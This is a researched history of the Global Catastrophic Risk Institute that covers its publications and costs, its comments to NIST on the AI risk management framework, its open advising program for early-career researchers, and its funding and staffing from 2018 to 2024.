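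Self-publishing gave GCRI more space than a journal might have. Baum and colleagues included an introduction to probability for readers new to risk analysis and a dataset of 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war, perhaps the largest available at the time. They presented the dataset as a first step toward estimating the probability of nuclear war, whereas the 2013 paper had given a numerical estimate. The dataset may be the more lasting contribution because other researchers can reuse it even if they reject the model.

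Although self-published, the probability report still took about three years from the grant, coming out on 8 March 2018. It carries a notice that GCRI's working papers have not necessarily been peer reviewed, and Baum marks both reports as unreviewed. Readers therefore have to judge for themselves whether the incidents are accurate and the scenarios complete, which is hard for the policy makers the report was meant for. A reasonable compromise would have been to send the central model to a journal and publish the dataset and introduction separately.

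Baum wrote in 2019 that self-publishing makes more sense for technical reports with a narrow audience than for mass-market books, especially if the organization can pay for editing, layout and promotion. GCRI had little money for any of these, but it self-published again in 2025 and 2026, for Baum's series on democracy.

### Who the co-authors were

Of GCRI's 39 academic works up to 2019, 20 have a single author, who in 16 cases is Baum. Another seven were written only by members of GCRI's leadership (Baum, Barrett, Wilson and de Neufville). This is less collaboration than GCRI describes. It says it emphasizes collaborative publishing because its subject needs people from many backgrounds, and that it publishes extensively with outside scholars at every career stage.

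The remaining 12 works, or 31 percent, had at least one other co-author. In six of them, the additional authors were all GCRI affiliates, assistants or people Baum advised. Only the other six, about 15 percent of all the works, had a co-author with no such tie.

Outside co-authors brought knowledge that GCRI lacked. Baum and Denkenberger worked with three others on a 2015 paper about feeding people after a catastrophe. One was Alan Robock, whose nuclear winter research the 2013 paper had cited. Roman Yampolskiy, who shared a Department of Homeland Security grant with Baum and Barrett, joined them on a 2017 paper about expert disagreement over artificial superintelligence.

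The largest collaboration was *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019), which had 14 authors, two of them from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Baum led the paper and had given a talk with the same title at a workshop in Gothenburg in September 2017.

Baum described the paper, which had 14 authors, as more of a consensus paper in which he had to hold back his bolder claims. He leans toward the view that researchers put too much emphasis on human extinction, but the published version says only that extinction risks "may not be categorically more important than large subextinction risks". A cautious statement that 14 researchers with different views were willing to sign may well persuade more people than a more forceful solo paper would have. The paper won the journal's award for outstanding paper in 2020.

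### What a paper cost in 2018

GCRI counted six research papers for 2018, which it produced with about 1.5 full-time workers and a budget of around $140,000. That is roughly $23,000 and a quarter of a worker's year per paper.

The cost per paper depends on what counts as a paper. The publications page lists five journal articles dated 2018, which would cost $28,000 each, or ten academic works of all kinds, at $14,000 each. The money and the papers also belong partly to different years, since the sponsor of the nuclear reports had paid in 2015.

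The $23,000 figure overstates the cost because the same budget paid for GCRI's other work that year, including a major effort to reach the US Congress. If all the other work took a third of the money, the average falls to about $15,600.

It also understates the cost, because GCRI did not pay its outside co-authors. The difference is small for most of the 2018 papers, which Baum wrote alone or with colleagues, but large for a paper like the one on long-term trajectories, for which GCRI had no dedicated funding. If each of Baum's 13 co-authors spent one week on it, their combined time would equal the quarter of a year that GCRI's own staff spent on an average paper.

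GCRI spent roughly $23,000 per paper, but that is not a fair estimate of what it would cost to produce one from scratch. Another $23,000 from a donor would not necessarily have produced another paper either, because Baum did most of the writing and his time was limited.

### What reviewers thought of the papers

Larks's yearly comparisons were among the few outside assessments of GCRI's work as a whole. In an early edition covering research from 2017, Larks called GCRI's productivity "especially noteworthy" given its budget. In the 2018 edition, Larks was again impressed by how much GCRI produced for the money, but noted that Baum had done most of the work and that the institute seemed too small.

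Larks had a mixed view of the individual papers in 2018:

- The trajectories paper, already available online, had a strong claim to become the default reference on its topic.
- The report on the impacts of nuclear war seemed diligent and useful, though Larks disclaimed expertise in the subject.
- Two papers on misinformation about superintelligence were plausible or sophisticated in places, but nearly all of their examples of bad actors were right-wing groups.
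- The paper on expert disagreement had a puzzling last step. It compared the views of two thinkers, Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, and then assigned a probability to each being right. Larks objected that this just gives the authors' own opinion back to them.

The last criticism is right about the paper's final number. Breaking the disagreement into separate claims can still be worthwhile because it shows which claims the two thinkers disagree about.

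These reviews are limited as evidence because Larks focused on AI and judged groups by their papers, which favors an institute that publishes a lot. Larks relied on papers partly because they are easier to measure than outreach. In the same edition, Larks reported that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with a planned budget of about $4.8 million for 2019, had published almost nothing in 2018 because it now kept most results private. Counting papers would make GCRI look far more productive, but would not measure the value of the unpublished work.

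In 2017 Adam Gleave won the right to direct a pool of donors' money, and he gave some of it to GCRI. He liked its work on nuclear war but advised it to put quality ahead of quantity. GCRI told Larks that it was paying attention to the problem and had made institutional changes.

In 2019, Oliver Habryka reviewed a GCRI proposal for the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the same field. According to Baum, Habryka found the research intellectually strong but was not confident it was having enough effect. He thought GCRI was writing mainly for policy makers, and he got less from its broad overviews than from its other papers.

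Baum replied that the papers had different audiences, which also included other researchers in the field, risk analysts and AI companies. He added, much as he had in 2015, that funders paid almost exclusively for work on particular risks. His reply is a fair defense of GCRI's choice of topics, but it doesn't show that the papers changed what anyone did.

Baum could offer only suggestive evidence of GCRI's influence. GCRI had argued early on that people worried about near-term AI and people worried about long-term AI should work together, and he pointed to two later publications and a large grant in the same spirit. Only one of the publications cited GCRI's work. Baum thought GCRI had probably been ahead of others, but said he did not know how much it had influenced any of the three.

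## 2018 to 2024: work with Congress, standards bodies and agencies

In 2018, alongside its research, GCRI led what it called a major outreach initiative to the US Congress on AI and national security. The outreach would have cost less than $50,000 even if it took a third of that year's budget.

Almost nothing else about the initiative is public. When GCRI announced it, Baum named no members or committees, did not say what GCRI had asked them to do and reported no results. There could be a good reason for this, since congressional staff may talk more freely if a visitor keeps the meeting private, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone used GCRI's advice. GCRI had more money for this kind of work by then, enough to pay Baum and de Neufville for research and outreach on AI in 2019.

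Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, though Baum's announcement did not mention it. When the commission asked for public comments in 2020, GCRI responded jointly with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at UC Berkeley. *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) presented the joint response as a way to pool expertise and show where the three agreed. It also put GCRI's name beside those of two larger organizations. People from both were involved in GCRI's next attempt to influence policy, which is also its best documented.

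### Why a voluntary framework was worth the effort

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Commerce Department that writes technical standards and guidance. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NIST to produce a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI.

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) explain in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that NIST's guidance could matter even though it is voluntary. An insurer or a court may expect a company to follow it as part of taking due care, and governments sometimes turn voluntary guidance into binding rules. The process was also unusually open. Anyone could email comments to NIST, so a small institute could take part without contacts in Congress.

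Tony Barrett started on the framework at the beginning of 2021, according to GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021). Gifts from Gordon Irlam supported most of GCRI's research that year, including the NIST work. GCRI thanked Jared Brown of FLI for an "instrumental role" in making the work possible.

The early work went well enough to attract further funding, and Barrett took two more posts, as a non-resident research fellow at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and as a senior policy analyst at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers. He remained GCRI's Director of Research. By the spring of 2022, he was telling readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that the framework and related standards were his main focus.

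### What Barrett and Baum asked NIST to do

The first submission, from UC Berkeley (2021), went to NIST on 15 September 2021 with six signatories, two of them from CHAI. NIST had already said it wanted to cover risks to society. The group asked it to specify three kinds: risks to democracy and security, risks to human rights and well-being, and global catastrophic risks. The group also wanted the first version to consider long-term dangers, because companies' near-term decisions could affect how large those dangers became.

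Addressing catastrophe alongside democracy and human rights was probably good tactics, because a submission about catastrophe alone might have looked eccentric to an agency that had to satisfy companies and civil rights groups. Barrett's Berkeley colleagues also knew more about the latter two subjects than GCRI did.

GCRI sent its own, much shorter response to the same request. Baum asked NIST to consider catastrophic risks explicitly and to have organizations update their risk analyses at least once a year. He also suggested calculating risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, including those for society. Under this formula, a very unlikely event can still rank as a serious risk if it would do enough harm.

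Baum acknowledged that many AI developers could not estimate the probability of something that had never happened, but he thought they might be better at judging specific factors that make a disaster more likely or more severe. The guidance paper that Barrett and his Berkeley colleagues published the next year takes this approach, so some of GCRI's thinking may have reached NIST through Berkeley. Barrett could equally have contributed the idea to both groups.

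Baum referred to "the most advanced future systems" and did not use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. GCRI was unsure at the time whether to raise AGI with officials. A warning could lead a government to reduce the danger, but it could also prompt the government to build AGI without proper safeguards. GCRI interviewed knowledgeable people about this in 2021 but had not reached an answer by the end of the year.

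Later in 2021, NIST published a concept paper that mentioned "catastrophic risks to society" and the need to keep ever more powerful AI systems aligned, or doing what people intend. The first full draft of the framework had no clear equivalent. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) asked NIST in April to put the passage back. They pointed out that one of NIST's information security guides already had a rating for a "catastrophic adverse effect", so NIST would be following its own precedent.

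In June the group went further and wrote guidance that NIST could use. Barrett and colleagues assumed that NIST might not have the resources to write detailed guidance on catastrophic risk itself. They kept to small pieces that NIST could accept or reject separately, and checked that each would fit the procedures companies already used. One piece takes NIST's existing scale for rating the impact of an event and adds factors that could make the impact catastrophic for society. These include:

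- a single model that many critical services depend on, so that all of them could fail together;
- a system whose developers have given it a badly specified goal;
- a system that could speed up AI development by writing code for its successors.

The group's last submission, in September 2022, suggested that NIST either list the guidance paper as a reference in the Playbook, the online companion to the framework, or copy several pages of the paper's text into the Playbook. Listing the paper was the easier option, and an official too busy to consider adding the text might well still agree to it.

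### What changed in the published framework

NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023. It also posted its drafts and the comments on them, so readers can compare the group's requests with the final version.

| NIST's draft | Request from Barrett's group | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations "will want to identify and track emergent risks" | Say that risk management "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking" them | Uses the requested wording |
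| Security includes "unexpected or adversarial use" of a model | Change "use" to "use (or abuse/misuse)" | "use (or abuse or misuse)" |
| "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" | "The product to be deployed is demonstrated to be safe" | "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be safe" |
| Development should stop where "catastrophic risks are present" | Keep this | Kept, with small edits |
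| Plan responses to "the most significant risks" | Cover all identified risks | Covers risks "deemed high priority" |
| Concept paper's passage on catastrophic risk and alignment left out | Restore it, perhaps in the section on challenges | Not restored to that section |

The first three rows are good evidence of influence. Someone else could have proposed the same edits, but it's unlikely that they would also have used the phrase "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking". The third edit is also substantive. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) explained that the draft could have given the impression that a company did not have to test a product for safety until after releasing it. Testing after release would be too late for a system that might cause a catastrophe.

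The evidence of influence is weaker for the sentence on stopping development, which matters most for GCRI's purposes. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) advises that when an AI system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, both development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organization can manage them. NIST had already included a version of this sentence in its second draft before the group commented in September, so the comments defended the sentence rather than introducing it.

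The group may have had a part in it earlier. In 2021 it had asked NIST to encourage organizations to consider avoiding AI systems that posed unacceptable risks. NIST's first draft then raised the question of whether a company should build a given system at all, and the group asked for something stronger. The second draft included the sentence about stopping. The group's requests may have helped, or NIST's staff or other commenters may have wanted this all along. The order of events fits both explanations equally well, and only NIST's staff could say which is right.

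Even this sentence leaves a lot to the company's judgment. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organization should tolerate, and it sets no threshold for what counts as "catastrophic". A developer that thinks its model is safe enough can continue while claiming to follow the framework.

Barrett and his co-authors revised their paper the month after version 1.0 of the framework came out. They wrote that NIST had so far treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge for the framework than as a subject for detailed guidance.

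Their influence on the companion documents is harder to establish. The revised paper opens with a note for readers referred to it by another document for help in identifying and rating impacts, so the group at least expected the kind of listing it had wanted in the Playbook. The group had also recommended a supplement for the most advanced general-purpose AI, and in July 2024 NIST published one on generative AI. The subjects overlap, but ChatGPT had been released in the meantime, and NIST would have had every reason to write about generative AI without prompting from the Berkeley group.

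### Sharing the credit

NIST held three workshops and many small meetings on the document and took written comments, and more than 240 organizations and individuals gave input, according to the website Rolling Thunder Security. Some wanted much the same things as Barrett's group. GovAI, a research organization in Oxford, asked for more emphasis on catastrophic risks to society and for a new heading on "Misuse/Abuse". The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* made a similar case in public.

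These efforts may not have been independent. Barrett had posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, inviting anyone in AI safety or governance who was preparing comments to email him. If some did, his influence was larger than his own submissions show, though outsiders can't tell by how much. The fact that several groups asked for the same thing would then be weaker evidence that NIST would have done it without him.

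Barrett's part in this work was credited to UC Berkeley. He signed the submissions to NIST with his Berkeley title and did not mention GCRI. The guidance paper lists all four authors under UC Berkeley. *NIST's AI risk management framework should address key societal-scale risks*, from CITRIS, a research center at the university, describes the 2021 submission as the work of the center's policy director and "her UC Berkeley colleagues", one of whom was Barrett. A reader would have no reason to suspect that GCRI was involved, and a count of policy documents that cite GCRI would miss Barrett's work.

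By September 2021 Berkeley had given Barrett a post, a well-known affiliation and colleagues who did much of the work. GCRI can claim credit for getting him started, which was valuable, but Brown's help makes it hard to say how much depended on GCRI. Without Irlam's money, FLI might have found Barrett another route to NIST or found someone else to do the work.

### The framework in 2026

Version 1.0 was still current in August 2026, when NIST said a revision was in progress. The White House had told NIST in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) still listed this task in March.

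Catastrophic risk is not on the list, so the sentence about stopping development may well survive. But misinformation was one of the subjects the Berkeley group asked NIST to cover in 2021. Changes to voluntary guidance need no vote in Congress, so they are fairly easy to win, and a later administration can reverse them.

NIST has continued to build on the framework. AlgeriaTech (2026) reported that on 7 April 2026 the agency released a concept note for a supplement on AI in critical infrastructure such as energy and health care. Baum's 2021 submission had used critical infrastructure as an example of where AI could cause a catastrophe, a concern many others shared. The agency's language has also changed considerably. In 2021, GCRI was unsure whether it was wise even to mention AGI, but a draft report on cyberattacks that NIST (2026) announced on 9 November refers throughout to "Super Intelligence"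 systems.

### The IEEE standard

GCRI was also involved in a second standard, P2863, which the IEEE, a professional association for engineers, was developing in 2021. It was a recommended practice for how organizations should govern their use of AI. Baum and Andrea Owe, an ethicist who had joined GCRI that year, were members of the expert working group writing it. GCRI said they were encouraging the group to address catastrophic risks and the interests of nonhumans.

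They were well placed to contribute because GCRI had new papers that year on AI corporate governance, AI certification schemes, and nonhumans in AI ethics. Joining the working group let them use this research in a document that companies might follow.

The "P" in P2863 marks a project that the IEEE has not yet approved as a standard. It is unclear whether P2863 ever got past that stage, or whether the group adopted anything Baum and Owe proposed. With NIST, anyone can compare the comments with the drafts, but a working group debates mostly among its own members. That is a serious drawback for a think tank that needs to show donors results, even if the work is just as useful.

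### From GCRI to the government

Barrett continued to work on AI standards at Berkeley after the framework came out. Tech Policy Press' *Anthony M. Barrett* describes him as a visiting scholar there, based in Washington and focused on general-purpose AI and catastrophic risks. In late 2024 he joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect computer networks and critical infrastructure. He was Senior Technical Advisor at its National Risk Management Center, according to GCRI. He left GCRI's staff but stayed on as a senior advisor.

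The NIST case suggests that a small institute can start policy work with very little money if it has one capable person and picks an open process at the right moment. Keeping the work is harder. Once Barrett's approach to NIST looked promising, Berkeley could offer him colleagues and a better-known affiliation, and the next funding went through Berkeley and its partner nonprofit. The government could then offer him a job inside the institution he had been trying to influence, which no think tank could do. GCRI had helped build a successful policy career, but most of the visible results now belonged to other organizations.

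There is a good argument that such an institute should work this way. GCRI exists to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and a larger GCRI is useful only as far as it helps with that. If a modest gift from Irlam led to four rounds of comments, a detailed guidance paper and some changes to a national framework, it was probably money well spent, whoever's name is on the documents. Holding Barrett back so GCRI could claim the results would have made the work worse. Barrett's move to Homeland Security may even give the subject the kind of "champion" inside government that Baum wanted in 2013.

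This argument is convincing about the value of the work, but GCRI still has a practical problem. An institute that keeps handing its successful projects to others has to find money and people for each new one, and it has little to show the next donor. GCRI could have avoided some of this. Barrett could perhaps have signed with both affiliations, as academics often do, and GCRI could publish a short account of what it paid for, what the group asked NIST to change and what NIST did. The account would take a few days to write and would give donors much better evidence than GCRI has offered for its outreach to Congress.

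## 2019 to 2025: open advising for early-career researchers

While Barrett worked on the NIST framework, GCRI also gave career advice to almost anyone who asked. It had long done this informally, including for Grant Wilson before he became deputy director. In 2019 it turned the practice into a yearly open call, the Advising and Collaboration Program.

The 2019 call was open to people at every career stage, but GCRI was especially interested in those with a doctorate or similar experience. De Neufville told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum that GCRI also had some preference for people in the Americas, for logistical reasons, and no money to pay collaborators. The next call, in January 2020, covered only certain AI projects, for which GCRI had some funding. GCRI's *Open Call for Advisees and Collaborators, August 2023* (2023) included students and early-career professionals as one of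 its five themes.

### From an email to a joint project

Participants started by sending a short email. In 2021, GCRI asked for a description of the person's background and interests, what they hoped to get from the program, a CV or website, and where they lived. Ideas for contributing to a GCRI project were helpful but optional. Baum or a colleague then usually arranged a phone or video call. GCRI might then introduce the person to someone else in its network, and a minority of participants later worked on a project.

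In 2021, six participants described their experiences for GCRI. Allan Suresh, who was finishing a bachelor's degree in Karnataka, India, was looking for an internship. GCRI had none to offer, so he asked to help with a paper on how AI projects could adopt safety techniques that outsiders had developed. The paper was mostly complete, but Baum took his comments, advised him on careers in AI safety and later invited him to join a project on machine ethics.

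Manon Gouiran, a research intern in Switzerland, wanted advice on whether to do a PhD. When Baum couldn't answer a question, he found someone who could. Gouiran also worked with Dakota Norris, a master's student at the University of Saskatchewan, on a project studying moral circle expansion (getting people to care about a wider range of beings) as a way to reduce catastrophic risk.

Aaron Martin was already studying catastrophic risk for a doctorate in sociology at Rutgers University and had long followed GCRI's work. After several conversations, he agreed to write a paper with GCRI on three decades of US policy toward asteroids and comets. GCRI had already worked out many of the main ideas when it invited him to contribute.

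Most participants got much less than this. GCRI spoke to 81 people and held 99 one-on-one advising calls in 2021, and spoke to 43 people and held 44 calls in 2023. These figures probably leave out meetings about joint projects, but the typical participant still seems to have had one conversation and perhaps an introduction. Baum also turned the advice he often repeated into a public post, so people could use it without speaking to him.

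### Why GCRI asked for so little

The program had "practically no barrier to entry", according to GCRI's *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021). GCRI wanted the field to be open and inclusive, and it thought many people lacked other ways to enter it. After the program's first year, GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019) described large unmet demand for career support, especially in places with few people working on these risks.

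The program was also a way to find collaborators, since a conversation is an easy way for a small institute to find out whether it could work with someone. When a forum reader asked what GCRI hoped to get from the first call, de Neufville said it wanted to encourage talented people to make careers in the field and to get to know them.

Choosing among applicants would also have taken time. GCRI never reported more than 96 inquiries in a year, so it could speak to most of the people who wrote in, probably with little more effort than careful selection would have taken. Selection might have turned away people like Suresh, who had little experience, or Norris, who first approached GCRI in 2019 with an interest in business.

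Advising left GCRI's small staff with less time for research. GCRI argued in 2020 that advising and research could support each other, because participants had made significant contributions to its AI projects. That is plausible for the people who joined a project. GCRI advised everyone else without getting research help in return, which may still have been worthwhile if the advice was good.

The program was also less open in practice than its rules suggest, because people had to hear about it first. In 2021, GCRI publicized it with help from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, the Future of Life Institute, and WANBAM, a mentoring program for women and non-binary people. All three were likely to reach people who already had some interest in the subject. In 2023, GCRI asked people how they had heard about the program, but its summary for that year doesn't report their answers.

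### How many people took part

| Year | Inquiries | People spoken to | One-on-one calls | Introductions | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 77 (estimate) | More than 50 | 40 | 27 | — |
| 2020 | 60 | 45 | 41 | 13 | More than 17 |
| 2021 | 96 | 81 | 99 | 44 | More than 24 |
| 2022 | 73 | 48 | 54 | 22 | More than 26 |
| 2023 | 50 | 43 | 44 | 54 | 15 |
| 2024 | — | 23 | — | 16 | — |

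A dash means GCRI's annual report for that year gives no figure. The 2022 row comes from GCRI's *Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2022). The 2019 count of people includes everyone GCRI dealt with, some perhaps only in group calls, and the 2020 count includes nine people GCRI met through an online conference.

GCRI did not publish the number of inquiries for 2019, but it was probably about 77. The 96 inquiries in 2021 were 25 percent more than in any earlier year, and the only round in 2020 drew 60, so the previous record must have been set in 2019.

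The totals overstate the decline after 2021 because GCRI counted replies over about 25 weeks in 2021, 22 in 2022 and only eight in 2023. The 2023 call drew 44 people, or more than five a week, compared with about four a week in 2021. Most people probably reply soon after a call goes out, which raises the weekly rate for the shorter period, but the figures don't show that interest was declining.

Staffing probably explains more of the change. GCRI held the most conversations in 2021, when its team reached its peak of five and McKenna Fitzgerald, then its project manager, was instrumental in running the program. By 2023, people were writing to Baum directly, and he planned to emphasize group conversations more. GCRI held three group calls that year. If each person took three hours of staff time, including emails and introductions, the 2021 program would have taken about six weeks of one person's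 full-time work and the 2024 program less than two. Six weeks is not much for a team of five, but it would have been more than a tenth of Baum's working year if he had done the work alone.

GCRI spoke to 60 percent of the people who wrote to it in 2020, 84 percent in 2021, 66 percent in 2022, and 86 percent in 2023. GCRI does not say why it didn't speak to the rest. Some may never have answered its reply, and others may have needed only an email.

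In his online biography, Baum puts the total at over 300 people in seven years, which would include 2025. The six years in the table add up to about 290, so only ten or so more people in 2025 would bring the total past 300. The total may count some people more than once, such as Norris, who took part in 2019, 2020 and 2021.

### From advisee to Fellow or employee

In 2021, GCRI began naming some outside collaborators as GCRI Fellows. The first group had 12 people from seven countries, ranging from undergraduates to senior professionals, according to GCRI (2021). Two of them had taken part in an earlier year's program and eight in the 2021 program, so about one in ten of the people GCRI spoke to in 2021 became a Fellow the same year. There were four Fellows in 2022 and three in 2024.

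A GCRI Fellowship is an award for work a person has already done with the institute, and nobody can apply for one. GCRI mentions no stipend where it describes the Fellowship on its Get Involved page, so the title probably carries no pay. GCRI has sometimes paid people for the work that earned it, though. In 2020 it gave small amounts to some participants who had contributed substantially to its AI projects, while others worked as volunteers. It regretted not being able to pay more of them, and by the 2021 call it again had some money for collaborators. Gordon Irlam provided most of the program's funding.

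A doctoral student with a stipend can work unpaid on a paper for a few months to gain experience and a line on a CV, but someone who has to earn a living may not be able to, even if the program is open to them. GCRI's flexible schedule helps a little, because people can fit the work around a job or a degree.

The 2024 Fellows were further along in their careers, so the fellowship was more a partnership between institutions than a first step into the field. *2024 GCRI Fellowship Program* (Baum, 2024) lists Orlanda Gill, who worked at the peace organization British Pugwash in London; Stephen Shore, a professor who directed a school of risk science in Atlanta; and Zakariyau Yusuf, who led the Tech Governance Project in Abuja, Nigeria. Shore was helping GCRI build connections with the insurance industry.

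Some Fellows got early research experience. Four participants in the 2021 program were due to present work with GCRI at that year's meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, which none had attended before. GCRI expected several co-authored papers to follow. One Fellow may later have written a major GCRI report, *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk*, on policies that address several risks at once. The institute's website lists both the report and the announcement of the first Fellows under the name Rumtin Sepasspour.

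Andrea Owe is the clearest example of a newcomer who became an employee. Owe interned at GCRI in 2018, working on the ethics of outer space while studying for a master's degree in philosophy. Owe then got a contract to work on AI ethics in 2020 and a full-time job in 2021. Trying people out like this is sensible for an institute that can't afford a bad hire. But Owe's internship came a year before the first open call, so it is weak evidence about the program. The full-time job also depended on GCRI having money for a salary, and the institute's page for people who want to get involved lists no job openings.

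### A paid fellowship for comparison

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, runs a very different program. Its Seasonal Fellows spend three months full-time in London or Washington, doing a supervised research project, attending seminars and meeting people in the field. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 81 people took part in 2025, although the director's introduction to the report gives the number as 74. GCRI spoke to 81 people in its busiest year.

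| | GCRI advising, 2021 | GovAI Seasonal Fellowships, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People who applied or wrote in | 96 | 18,000 applications |
| People who took part | 81 | 81 |
| Usual involvement | One call | Three months full-time |
| Location | Anywhere with a phone or internet connection | London or Washington |
| Pay | None for advice; some for project work | Yes |
| Rough cost per person | $190 | $32,000, plus office and other costs |

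GCRI's main expense for the program in 2019 was a $150 phone subscription, or less than $3 per participant, not counting staff time. GCRI was then operating on about $250,000 a year, which, divided between its two full-time workers, comes to a little over $60 an hour, or about $190 for three hours of staff time per participant. Both per-participant costs are estimates.

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025 and doesn't say how much went to the fellowship. About 60 percent was staff costs, which include the fellows. GovAI averaged roughly 35 staff during the year, and its 81 three-month fellows were equivalent to about 20 more. If everyone cost the same per month, a fellow would have cost about $32,000 for the three months. The true figure may be lower if fellows earn less than permanent staff, but it would still be far above GCRI's.

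For the price of one GovAI fellow, then, GCRI could in principle talk to around 170 people. But a fellow gets much more help than someone who has one call, so this doesn't make GCRI's program 170 times better value. A fellow has about 500 working hours to learn how to do research with a supervisor, and leaves with a finished project. One call can help someone decide whether to do a PhD or whom to talk to next, but it can't teach them to write a good paper.

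GCRI's program is most useful for people who can't relocate or aren't yet ready for a program like GovAI's. GovAI had more than 200 applications for each place, and a student with no research experience would have little chance. GCRI could also advise people on nuclear war or biosecurity as well as AI. It heard from people in India, Jordan, Rwanda, Nepal and Kenya, but most of those who wrote in 2021 and 2022, and about half of those who wrote in 2023, lived in the United States or the United Kingdom.

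GCRI and GovAI also differ less in reach than they seem to. GovAI pays for visas, so some of its staff or fellows must come from abroad. It also runs a remote, part-time policy course, which 16 people completed in 2025. This course may be a better model for GCRI than a full fellowship, because participants get 12 weeks of study and seminars without having to move.

### Whether it changed anyone's career

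GCRI has published many figures on what its staff did but very few on what happened to participants afterwards. For example, it reported 54 introductions in 2023, up from 22 in 2022, but the count doesn't show whether an introduction led to a job or got no reply. The number of people GCRI spoke to fell slightly over the same period. GCRI may have become much better at connecting people, or it may have introduced more participants to one another, which takes only an email.

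The testimonials are more informative, but GCRI published them to promote the program, and all six are very positive. Most of the writers were still working with Baum at the time and had good reason to be polite. The strongest comes from Courtney Tee, who had just finished a graduate degree and had little idea how to start a career in the field. A year after the first call with GCRI, Tee had a job in measurement and strategy at a peacemaking organization, "in large part" because of the network GCRI had helped to build. This is good evidence that the program can work, but a donor can't learn from it how often it does.

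Credit can be hard to assign even for one person. Uliana Certan, another 2021 Fellow, found 80,000 Hours first, then joined WANBAM's mentoring program and met Fitzgerald through an introduction there. All three organizations could reasonably count Certan as a success.

To measure the program's effect, GCRI would have to ask every participant what they were doing before their first call, one year later, and three years later. It would also need to know whether each introduction led to anything and what participants thought they would have done without the advice. GCRI doesn't appear to have published anything like this. GovAI has gone further by building its first comprehensive database of alumni careers. It reports that about 60 percent of former fellows were in a longer-term AI governance role a year after finishing.

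But GovAI's 60 percent doesn't show how much difference its fellowship made either. People who win one of 81 places from 18,000 applications might well have found good jobs anyway. GovAI could check this by following applicants who narrowly missed a place. GCRI has no such comparison group, because it spoke to most of the people who wrote to it, and the rest may have lost interest. Its best option is probably to ask the people it advised for specific examples, such as a job they heard about through a GCRI introduction, and check a few of these with the person they were introduced to.

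Most participants' later careers are hard to trace from what GCRI has published. Tee had found work in the field by the end of 2021. The other five who wrote testimonials were still studying, interning or working on joint projects, and their papers were unfinished. Of the 2024 Fellows, Yusuf has the most visible continuing connection with GCRI, because Baum now sits on the advisory board of the Tech Governance Project. Yusuf was already running that organization when GCRI announced the Fellowship, so the Fellowship didn't lead to that role.

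## 2019 to 2024: growth to five staff, few funders, and the fall to one

GCRI could offer Andrea Owe a full-time job in 2021 because it had more money than ever before. It had set out to grow in late 2018, when Baum asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for $1.5 million over three years, or $500,000 a year. GCRI was then operating on about $140,000 a year. Most of the new money would pay the three leaders (Baum, Barrett and Robert de Neufville), and a modest amount would be left for expansion.

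GCRI had already raised $250,000 of this, enough to pay Baum and de Neufville to work on AI in 2019. The money probably came from Gordon Irlam, whose first gift matches it in amount and subject. The post drew no comments, though donors may have replied in private.

GCRI never reached the appeal's target of $500,000 a year, but its stated budgets for 2019, 2020 and 2021 add up to about $950,000, or 63 percent of the three-year target.

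### Money and staff, year by year

| Year | Core team | Annual budget | Reserves would last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | $140,000 | — |
| 2019 | 3 | $250,000 | — |
| 2020 | 4 | $300,000 | Beginning of 2022 |
| 2021 | 5 | $400,000 | Beginning of 2023 |
| 2022 | 4 | $350,000 | Early 2024 |
| 2023 | 2 | — | — |
| 2024 | 2, then 1 | — | — |

All budgets are GCRI's own round figures, and a dash marks an unconfirmed figure. The team numbers come from the people GCRI named each year, some of whom worked part-time.

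In 2020 GCRI hired McKenna Fitzgerald as project manager and research assistant. It planned to grow cautiously in case the pandemic reduced donations. Owe joined in 2021, bringing the team to five.

GCRI had five staff for less than a year. De Neufville, who had been involved since 2013, left that December. GCRI promoted Fitzgerald to deputy director and decided to let things settle before hiring anyone else. Baum later dated the peak of five to 2021–2022, but the annual reports list only four people for 2022.

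Owe and Fitzgerald then left within about a month of each other, around the end of 2022. In January 2023, GCRI said in a statement that its team now consisted only of white men from very similar backgrounds, and that it was not happy about this. The two founders carried on until Barrett took his government post in late 2024.

GCRI's 2024 annual report doesn't mention a budget or reserves, although GCRI considered closing that year. The budgets for earlier years are annual rates and don't show what GCRI received or spent.

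GCRI's budgets for 2019 through 2022 total $1.3 million, and it ended 2022 with enough money for a little over a year, or perhaps $350,000 to $400,000. It therefore needed about $1.65 million or more over those four years, including any savings from before 2019. The gifts with known amounts total about $1 million, which leaves about $650,000 or more unaccounted for. Irlam's later gifts may make up most of that, and smaller donors and old savings could make up the rest.

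### The two main funders

Irlam gave GCRI $250,000 twice, a year apart, for work on AI. He continued to fund AI research in 2021 and 2022, according to GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), and he supported the Advising and Collaboration Program in 2023. GCRI thanked him in its annual reports for 2021 and 2022 without stating the amounts.

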